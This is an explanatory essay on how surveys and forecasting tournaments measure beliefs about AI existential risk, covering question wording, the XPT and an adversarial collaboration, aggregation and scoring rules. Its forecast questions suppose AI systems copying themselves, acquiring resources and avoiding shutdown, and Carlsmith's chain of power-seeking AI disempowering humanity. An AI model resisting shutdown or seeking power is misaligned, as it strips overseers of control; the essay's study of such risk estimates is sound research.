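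A survey team could separate these cases with a few follow-up questions. Asking people to restate the question in their own words would reveal anyone who thought the event had to cause both 50 deaths and $100 billion in damage. Asking them to list the events they pictured would reveal whether blackouts came to mind. The team could then describe a blackout and ask whether it would count and how likely it was. If experts and the public agreed on what counts and pictured similar events but still gave different probabilities, they would differ in belief.

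Analysts could also use the lists to estimate how much of a gap comes from differences in what people pictured. The table uses invented averages, chosen to match LEAP's 62% and 35%.

| Events the respondent pictured | Share of experts | Experts' average estimate | Share of the public | Public's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, cyberattacks and AI turning on people | 70% | 74% | 30% | 63% |
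| Only AI turning on people | 30% | 34% | 70% | 23% |
| Everyone | 100% | 62% | 100% | 35% |

If the public had pictured these events in the same proportions as experts, its average estimate would have been 0.7 × 63% + 0.3 × 23% = 51%. In this example, differences in what the two groups pictured account for 16 points of the 27-point gap. The other 11 points reflect disagreement between experts and members of the public who pictured the same event.

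Misreading still wouldn't explain all of those 16 points, because some people leave an event off their list when they think it can't happen, so the team would also need to ask whether a blackout counts. The order of the questions also matters. People who give a number first may then list events that justify it, while people who list events first may think of more disasters and raise their estimates. Randomly assigning half of each group to list events first would show how large that effect is. If listing events first raised the public's estimate towards 62% and barely moved the experts', at least part of the gap would come from which events people had in mind when they answered.

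## How much disagreement remains once the terms are defined?

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which participants worked from the same written definitions and had weeks or months to discuss their answers. Most of the disagreement about AI risk remained in both projects. If participants had disagreed mainly because they used words differently, their estimates should have converged.

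### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the XPT from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the results in the same summary list 88 superforecasters. For AI, "extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

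Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, each team could read another team's arguments. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments, which gave participants a reason to persuade each other. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the later dates it used reciprocal scoring. Under this method, each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores.

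| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause, not just AI, was 1%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that four months of discussion did not materially move either side towards the other. They also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

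The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 than about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction, and they weren't divided over how many survivors are compatible with "extinction". If we treat each group's medians as one person's views, and assume that any extinction would also count as a catastrophe, the experts gave a catastrophe a 25% chance of ending in extinction (3% ÷ 12%), and the superforecasters gave it 18%.

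The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about timing. The experts' estimate for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave estimates on the assumption that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the AI experts gave it 6% and 7%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for 2100, but only a little more than twice theirs for 2200.

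Hadshar also reports that the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI. But the later question asked about "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it. Superforecasters had already given extinction from any cause a 1% chance in the tournament, so the increase may come entirely from the broader wording.

The people who best predicted others' answers were less worried than the rest. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. The gap is much smaller than between the full groups, but the expert median comes from only five people, and being good at predicting what others think doesn't make someone right about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute later found the two groups about equally accurate on shorter-term questions, so their records don't show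 which group is right either.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers suspected that the XPT's participants hadn't understood each other, because team discussions had dwindled and few of the experts seemed able to make the case for AI risk well. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The organisers expected the 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of the concerned participants.

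The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered human extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. Such a collapse meant that for at least a million years, either world output would stay below $1 trillion a year (about 1% of its present level) or the population would stay below one million. The definition excluded a comfortable but permanent life under the control of machines, and a future in which everyone chooses to become a digital being. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a chosen panel thought the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

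The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress. Only one gave a reason related to the definition, having moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people might survive.

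Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite sides met on video calls and summarised each other's views. When asked afterwards for the other side's best arguments, each group mostly gave the ones that side had given for itself. For example, the sceptics said that killing everyone is very hard, and the concerned group listed that among the sceptics' best arguments.

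The sceptics were also somewhat concerned about the danger. One called a 1% risk high, and in the XPT both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

Rosenberg and colleagues also checked whether the dispute was about a few people surviving an AI catastrophe. They asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than those for existential catastrophe. That is true of the ratio between the medians, which was 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. But the gap in percentage points was wider, at 31 compared with about 20.

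### Would new evidence close the gap?

The project mainly looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer to agreement. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

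Rosenberg and colleagues show the expected effect on two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If the answer turned out to be yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, leaving them 30.3 points apart. If it was no, Yael would go down to 19.4% and they would be 19.2 points apart. Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into about 22%. The expected gap is then

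0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

or about one point less than before. (They give 21.5, apparently because they measured disagreement on another scale and converted the result.) Most of the convergence would come from concerned participants worrying less if the tests found nothing.

We would also expect this result from a dispute about words, since no discovery can settle one. The answers to a question about economic growth are better evidence that the two sides hold different beliefs, because 15% growth is much less open to interpretation than "doom". Participants estimated the chance that, in some year before 2070, world output would be more than 15% above its previous peak. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. The highest answer from a sceptic, 11.2%, was below the lowest from the concerned group, 15%.

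Even so, the growth question had a rule that could change an answer: output from AI systems counted only if humans controlled those systems. Stella, a participant in the concerned group, reasoned that such growth would show that people could control powerful AI. She put existential catastrophe at 1% if the growth happened and about 20% if it didn't. Vincent, also in the concerned group, saw growth mainly as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and gave 60% if it happened and 14% if it didn't. Someone could easily side with Vincent just because they had overlooked the rule about human control.

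Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that people asked to suppose an AI will resist being shut down may imagine different events. A worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a trivial case that barely meets the definition. They could seem to disagree about what the event would mean even if they would react identically to the same event. A more detailed definition would reduce this effect but couldn't remove it, because a definition doesn't determine which qualifying event is most likely.

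### A wider outcome and a thousand years

The two groups disagreed much less when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, whether through misuse, the AI's intention or an accident. They also included the world's population falling by more than half, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
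|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the chances of a bad outcome that Rosenberg and colleagues highlight, 40% according to the concerned group and 30% according to the sceptics. Adding the first three rows instead gives 39% and 39.6%, which puts the two groups even closer together. The two methods give different results because medians of separate answers don't have to add up to 100%.

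This near-agreement doesn't mean that the original dispute was about words. Widening the outcome but keeping the 2100 deadline cut the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to less than five, though the gap rose from 20 to 27 percentage points. Only the longer horizon reduced both measures. People can agree about a risk over the long term and still disagree about how likely it is in the near term and what to do about it now.

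The two groups also expected different things to go wrong, which the totals don't show. For the period before 2100, the concerned group put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. The sceptics thought a large fall in well-being from people misusing AI was more likely than the concerned group did, at 4% against 2%. A survey that asked only about "bad outcomes from AI" this millennium would have missed nearly everything the two groups disagreed about.

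Wording may account for some of the disagreement about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned participants and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the median date for displacement was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement would include people following the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or gradually turning themselves into AI. Someone who counts such futures could name a much earlier date than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same events.

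### Sorting the arguments by type

While the two forecasting projects compared people's probabilities, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined the reasons people give. The study, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast is a long-form interview show whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives.

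Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects, broke the arguments into premises and labelled each premise by type. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. The models then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) as contradictory and looked for the premises responsible. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled.

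The table gives the average share of each type among the roots. The first three examples come from a comparison of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. The last two are invented.

| Type | Example | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Could many well-behaved AI systems make a disaster recoverable? | 40.1% |
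| Forecast | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | 25.7% |
| Factual | Does the history of countermeasures apply to disasters that allow no second chance? | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Would it be bad if AI replaced humanity? | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Is permanent captivity an existential catastrophe? | About 4% |

The last figure is 100% minus the other four. The same subtraction shows that about 5.5% of the premises were definitional, so guests disagreed about definitions slightly less often than we would expect from that share. In the debate about AI companions, where people argue over what counts as a real relationship, definitions caused a little more disagreement than expected, but the difference could be due to chance.

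The 4% probably understates how often people talk past each other. Before looking for causes, the models discarded the 18% of pairs whose conclusions didn't conflict, but disputes over words often involve compatible conclusions. For example, if one guest says that AI won't kill everyone and another says that it will permanently take control, both could be right. Some of the discarded pairs may have been about different subjects, so we can't add the whole 18% to the 4%.

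Models can also miss a difference in meaning that nobody states. The models inferred about 40% of the definitional premises because the speakers had left them unspoken. If two guests use "existential risk" in different senses without defining it, a model may record a disagreement about the future. Koçak and colleagues had two people check 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. That is good evidence that the models reported the arguments faithfully, but the reviewers didn't check how the models classified disagreements between speakers.

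The choice of podcast should also reduce the number of disagreements over definitions, because Fridman tries to clear up ambiguous terms during interviews. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so a few guests with unusual arguments can affect many comparisons.

Even a perfect count of each type of disagreement would not show how much each affects people's probability estimates. A classifier would count a disagreement over the meaning of a term only once, even if it changed someone's answer tenfold.

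### How far can definitions move the estimates?

The XPT allows a rough comparison of how much definitions and beliefs affect estimates. For 2100, the AI experts' median was four times as high for catastrophe (the death of a tenth of humanity) as for extinction, and the superforecasters' was nearly six times as high. When both groups used the same definition, the experts' median was six to eight times the superforecasters'. Mixing up the definitions could have hidden nearly all of this disagreement or greatly exaggerated it. If the experts had answered about extinction and the superforecasters about catastrophe, their medians would have been 3% and 2.13%. If the experts had answered about catastrophe and the superforecasters about extinction, the medians would have been 12% and 0.38%, a 32-fold gap.

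In the adversarial collaboration, the choice of outcome changed the sceptics' median proportionally much more than the concerned group's. The sceptics' median was 0.12% for existential catastrophe and 7.6%, about 63 times as high, for the wider set of outcomes before 2100. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 35%. Even if the sceptics had used the wide definition and the concerned group the narrow one, the concerned group's median would still have been 2.6 times as high. Within each project, everyone had the same written definition, so differences in definition can explain little of the gap, except where the rules left room for interpretation.

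We can't assume the same of the public. The forecasters had precise definitions and many hours to think about them, and the organisers of the second project chose people who already disagreed strongly. Most opinion polls define neither "destroy humanity" nor "AI". In the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey, switching to odds with examples moved estimates by far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters. Different readings could explain much of the spread in the public's answers, but nobody seems to have measured how much would remain if people first agreed on what the question meant.

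## How should a question about AI risk be written and tested?

A survey team needs a question that people interpret the same way before it can tell how much of the public's disagreement is about AI rather than about what the question means. "How likely is AI doom?" leaves respondents to assume their own outcome, cause, date and conditions. The team can specify these one at a time, but each choice leaves something out.

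### Rebuilding "How likely is AI doom?"

The first step is to replace "doom" with an outcome that someone could observe.

> How likely is it that at least 10% of the world's population will die within a period of five years?

This threshold is close to the XPT's, which makes the results easier to compare. It leaves out a bloodless takeover by machines, which many people would call doom, so the team would need a separate question for it. Answers using this threshold would also reveal little about the risk of extinction. The XPT's limit for extinction, 5,000 survivors, means the death of 99.99994% of humanity. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), guesses that many forecasters actually picture losses of 99% to 99.99%. Even the higher figure would leave about 800,000 people alive, 160 times the limit. He suggests asking about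 several fractions between the two thresholds.

The next step is to say what part AI must play.

> How likely is it that at least 10% of the world's population will die within a five-year period, in a disaster that would not have happened without AI?

A question can count any disaster that would not have happened in the same way without AI. This includes a terrorist designing a virus with AI's help, but also a war that starts on an AI system's bad advice, which some respondents would want to exclude. LEAP's wording, "directly caused by AI", is stricter, but respondents must decide what counts as direct. The looser test also becomes easier to meet over time. If AI runs most power grids and armies by 2080, hardly any disaster would have happened in the same way without it.

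Then comes the date.

> How likely is it that, before 1 January 2100, at least 10% of the world's population will die within a five-year period, in a disaster that would not have happened without AI?

If a question uses a fixed end date, the period it covers gets shorter each time the team repeats the survey. Someone who believes the risk is a steady 0.1% a year should answer about 7.0% at the start of 2027 and 6.1% ten years later, even though their view hasn't changed. Asking about risk "within the next 100 years" keeps the period the same length, but each round then covers different years.

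The fourth step is to state the condition.

> How likely is it that, before 1 January 2100, a disaster that would not have happened without AI will kill at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period? Take into account any laws, treaties and safeguards you expect.

The answer now combines a forecast about technology with one about politics. A second version could ask people to assume that governments don't restrict AI. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose measuring a particular policy's effect by asking forecasters to suppose it starts immediately. The forecasters then don't have to consider whether the policy is politically possible, or whether governments adopted it only because AI had already become dangerous.

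The team also has to explain how to answer, so it adds three sentences.

> Answer with a percentage from 0 to 100. You can use decimals, such as 0.01%. An answer of 50% means that the disaster is exactly as likely to happen as not.

Dreksler and colleagues gave respondents a similar explanation of 0%, 50% and 100%. Such an explanation may discourage people from writing 50 when they mean "no idea". Choosing a range is quicker than filling in a blank box, but ranges lose information about small risks. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the lowest range was "under 5%", so the researchers would have counted estimates of 4% and one in a million both as 2.5%.

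Finally, the team checks what people understood, after they have given an estimate.

> Which of these would count? (a) A virus designed with AI kills a billion people in two years. (b) AI systems take over every government without killing anyone. (c) A nuclear war kills two billion people within a year, after an AI system mistakes a flock of birds for missiles.

The first and third examples count. The form then gives the correct answers and lets people change their estimates. The team keeps both estimates to see how much difference the clarification made. But the examples can suggest scenarios people hadn't considered, so someone who raises their estimate may have misread the question or may not have thought of an accidental war. Excluding everyone who fails the check would be simpler, but the remaining sample would be better than the population at reading questionnaires.

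### Listening to people answer

A team can find many misreadings before the survey starts through cognitive interviews, in which test respondents think aloud as they answer. The interviewer may also ask them to restate the question or explain how they reached a number. The interviews can reveal, for example, that two people both wrote 5% but one was imagining a virus and the other mass unemployment.

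AI Impacts had test respondents explain aloud, as they took its survey, how they understood the questions and worked out their answers. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. Testing raised doubts about how people read the question on full automation of labor (FAOL), but they kept nearly all the old wording because changing it would have made the results harder to compare with earlier rounds. For two questions, they gave one random group the old version and another a revised one. If the answers match, a team can switch to the better wording and still compare results with earlier rounds.

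Testers often interview 5 to 15 people, which is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If one respondent in ten misreads a question, the chance that at least one of ten interviewees misreads it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. With 30 interviewees, the chance is 96%. People who have to explain their answers may also read more carefully than people taking a survey at home.

Odd answers in the final data can reveal problems that the interviews missed. Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much funding, computing power or other inputs. They received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. In the timing questions, some respondents wrote a year such as 2033 when the form asked for a number of years, and the analysts corrected these answers by subtracting 2023.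 They couldn't correct the answer of someone who misread "disempowerment", because the resulting percentage would look like any other.

### Reporting more than one number

Interviews can show that people read a question in different ways, but not how much this changes the average. To measure that, a team has to assign several wordings at random, as AI Impacts does, and publish the result for each. A fair summary of its 2023 extinction questions is that, depending on the wording, the mean was 14.4% to 19.4%, the median was 5% or 10%, and 41% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

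Quoting only the general wording's mean of 16.2% would make the result look too precise. The usual margin of error for that mean is about 1.2 percentage points either way, but it accounts only for chance variation in who answered. The range across wordings is much wider, at five points. Individual researchers differed even more, and the middle half of their answers to the general wording spanned 19 points.

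Testing several wordings takes a large sample. If 600 people are divided evenly among four wordings and their answers vary as much as the researchers' did, the difference between any two group means has a margin of error of about five points. A survey of that size could easily miss a gap like the 3.2 points between AI Impacts' general and loss-of-control wordings.

A report should also keep to what the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented one figure as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, and the institute corrected it after criticism from a reader. The question had asked what share of LEAP's panellists would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the rapid scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23%. That answer is the probability of an event if it comes from someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone on the panel will choose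 "rapid", but not if it comes from someone who is sure that about a quarter of the panel will.

### Asking about very small chances

Percentages are familiar, and most published estimates use them. Evidence is mixed on whether people understand them better than frequencies such as "1 in 100". *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability, whereas earlier research had favoured frequencies. The review also describes an experiment in which people deciding whether to warn of winds above 20 knots made few errors when shown the chance of winds above that speed, but far more when shown the chance of winds below it. A survey about catastrophe should probably ask for the chance of catastrophe, not of survival.

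Odds make tiny probabilities easy to write, but the main evidence on their use for extinction is the public survey that also added examples of rare events, so it can't show the effect of odds alone. Frequencies require people to imagine a group of cases. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, Dutch cancer specialists found it difficult or impossible to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, because the cancer was rare. A frequency question about extinction would require people to picture a hundred Earths, which is no easier. The researchers also tried lotteries, in which people choose between gambles until their choices reveal a probability. The specialists often found the situations hard to imagine, and the method took too long.

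On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. A 10-centimetre line from 1 in 100 million to certainty would have 1.25 centimetres for each factor of ten, enough to separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1 million. But its midpoint would be 1 in 10,000, so people who mark the middle because they have no idea would lower the average instead of raising it. Stan Pinsent, another reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's plans, suggested first asking whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, then narrowing the range. Nobody seems to have tested either method on AI risk.

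Reference risks, such as death by lightning, can inform people's estimates or simply anchor them. Morris proposes asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, a method psychologists use to study how people judge sensations such as brightness. Respondents then don't have to produce a tiny number. Comparisons can also expose contradictions, such as when someone calls AI more dangerous than asteroids but has given it a lower probability.

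This evidence is too limited to show which method is most accurate for estimating extinction risk. Cautious researchers could ask for a percentage with decimals, follow it with comparisons to both common and rare risks, and publish the estimates from before and after the comparisons.

### Asking once or asking a group

A one-shot survey can reach thousands of people, and nobody's answer influences anyone else's. But respondents can't ask what a word means or learn about something they overlooked. A Delphi study, such as the one Saeri and colleagues ran, lets participants learn from each other's reasons. Everyone is anonymous, so a famous professor's views carry no extra weight.

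The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a group discussion. Each participant studies the question and makes a private estimate, usually a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names and leads the discussion. Participants share evidence and sort out different readings of the question, but they don't have to agree. Each participant then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

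Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups to estimate 14 future outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef, and later compared the estimates with what happened. The discussions helped clear up ambiguous wording, and the revised estimates were generally more accurate. This is good evidence that a group can correct misreadings, though estimates about a reef are much easier to check than estimates about humanity's future.

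Discussion is less likely to produce agreement about AI, and Karger and colleagues saw little agreement in the XPT. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some exchanges made no progress. For example, an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would dismiss them as one philosopher's opinion. Other participants did change their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. Answers given after a discussion are no longer independent, because one persuasive speaker may have moved ten people. The organisers should therefore also publish the estimates people gave beforehand.

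### Breaking the event into steps

Decomposition means splitting an event into steps and estimating the probability of each, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the event. People may find it easier to think about two chances of 10% and one of 1% than about a single chance of 1 in 10,000.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 in six steps. The table gives his probabilities and shows how the result changes if the probability of every step is ten percentage points lower or higher, with a maximum of 100%.

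| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Ten points lower | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and pursues goals | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem attractive | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
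| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 1.6% | 5% | 12.7% |

Small errors in the same direction change the total almost eightfold. People can easily underestimate the probability of later steps if they forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage while seeking power, human control would look much weaker than it does today, but a respondent might still answer with today's world in mind. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

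Listing separate causes can produce the opposite error. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 4% chance when asked directly might, when asked about each cause, give engineered viruses 2%, war 2%, a machine takeover 3% and everything else 1%, which adds up to 8%. Support theory predicts this increase. Grilo guesses that splitting up the extinction question would greatly lower the estimates. That is plausible if forecasters multiply the probabilities of successive steps, but not if they add the probabilities of separate causes.

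The team can ask for the probability of an overall risk and of its parts, then show respondents any mismatch. Pinsent suggests spelling out what their answers imply. For example, a respondent who gives a 1% chance of extinction from biological causes and a 0.8% chance of extinction from natural pandemics would see that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could then correct either number.

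Some steps are more informative than others. Karger and colleagues measure this with an evidence ratio. If A is a possible early event, the ratio is roughly

evidence ratio = |mean forecast if A happens − mean forecast if it doesn't| / average standard deviation of the forecasts in each case.

In one example, A is the event that AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030. The chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 is 45% if A happens and 10% if it doesn't. If the standard deviation were 10 points in each case, the ratio would be (45 − 10) ÷ 10 = 3.5. If A were instead the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, the ratio would be about zero, because the result wouldn't change anyone's growth forecast.

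A very low total also depends on the reasoning behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument is sound*. Suppose a chain of steps gives one in a million, and its author is 99% sure that the argument is sound but would put the risk at 1% if it weren't. The overall probability is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

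### Combining the answers

Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together and take the fifth root:

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.036.

Converting back gives 0.036 / 1.036 ≈ 3.5%. The next table shows how much one person can change each result.

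| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 90% instead of 50% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| One in a million instead of 0.1% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0% instead of 0.1% | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers, but it is still the right number to bet on for someone who thinks each of the five answers is equally likely to be right. The median is the middle answer and ignores how extreme the others are. The geometric mean of odds gives very small answers much more influence, and a single zero makes it zero. Surveys of AI researchers contain many zeros, so an analyst would have to replace them with some small number, and that choice could determine the result.

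For ordinary events, researchers can check which forecasting method works best. In *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in prediction markets or state probabilities in polls, covering 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But polls of forecasters working in teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and adjusted the combined forecasts for systematic over- or underconfidence. For extinction, nobody has a forecasting record to use as a weight, and nobody can check how large the adjustment should be. The choice could change the estimate a lot. For example, raising the odds to the power of 1.5, which moves a forecast away from 50%, would turn 5% into 1.2%.

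Averaging works best on errors that point in different directions. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* notes that experts' judgements vary even when the cases are identical, and averaging cancels out some of that noise. But averaging can't correct for people answering different questions. Suppose the three lowest answers above were about extinction and the two highest were about any permanent loss of human control. The mean is then about 2% for extinction and 30% for loss of control, and the overall mean of 13.2% estimates neither. If three-fifths of the sample, rather than two-fifths, took the broader reading, the overall mean would rise to 18.8% without any change in beliefs. Surveying 5,000 people would only measure this mixture more precisely. The median and the geometric mean of odds have the same problem. The team can solve it only by finding out which question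 each person answered and reporting the two groups separately.

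## Can estimates of rare, distant events be shown to be calibrated?

Even when everyone in a survey understands the question the same way, their answers can be far from the truth. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against the outcome, so researchers have tried judging forecasters by their accuracy on shorter-term questions, how well they predict one another's answers, or the verdict of a later panel.

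### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect the smallest penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, which most tournaments use, is proper, and so is the logarithmic score. If f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier penalty = 2(f − x)²

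logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened).

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f. The expected Brier penalty is

2[p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²] = 2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p).

The reported probability f affects only the first term, which is zero when f = p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between f and x, someone who believed the probability was 5% would do best by reporting 0%.

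Even under a proper scoring rule, two low forecasts of a single event score almost the same if the event doesn't happen. The table compares the scores for forecasts of 5% and one in a million under both rules.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.051 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| One in a million | Almost 0 | 0.000001 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

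Suppose one forecast gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it a one-in-a-million chance. The event is only about 1.05 times as likely not to happen under the lower forecast as under the higher one (0.999999 ÷ 0.95). If it doesn't happen, someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now favour the lower one by about 51% to 49%.

### How many cases would it take?

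A long series of non-events can help distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose 60 independent disasters could each have happened last year, and none did. If each had a 1% chance, the probability of that result is 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.547. If each had a 5% chance, it is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. The first figure is about 12 times the second, which is fairly strong evidence for 1% over 5%. Distinguishing between smaller probabilities takes a much longer series. It would take about 250 non-events to favour one in a million over 1% by the same factor, and about 2,500 to favour it over 0.1%.

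There is no such series for extinction. Someone who estimates a 5% chance of extinction over the next 75 years, with the risk spread evenly, gives humanity a chance above 99% of surviving the next decade. Ten years of survival would therefore be very weak evidence against the estimate. The scoring incentive also fails, because forecasts can be scored only if someone survives, and in that case a forecast of zero scores best.

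Scientists can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this wouldn't work for AI. There have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and a trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that track records can't expose people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports each probability exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. They calculate that we would need on the order of 100 million forecasts from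 each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule.

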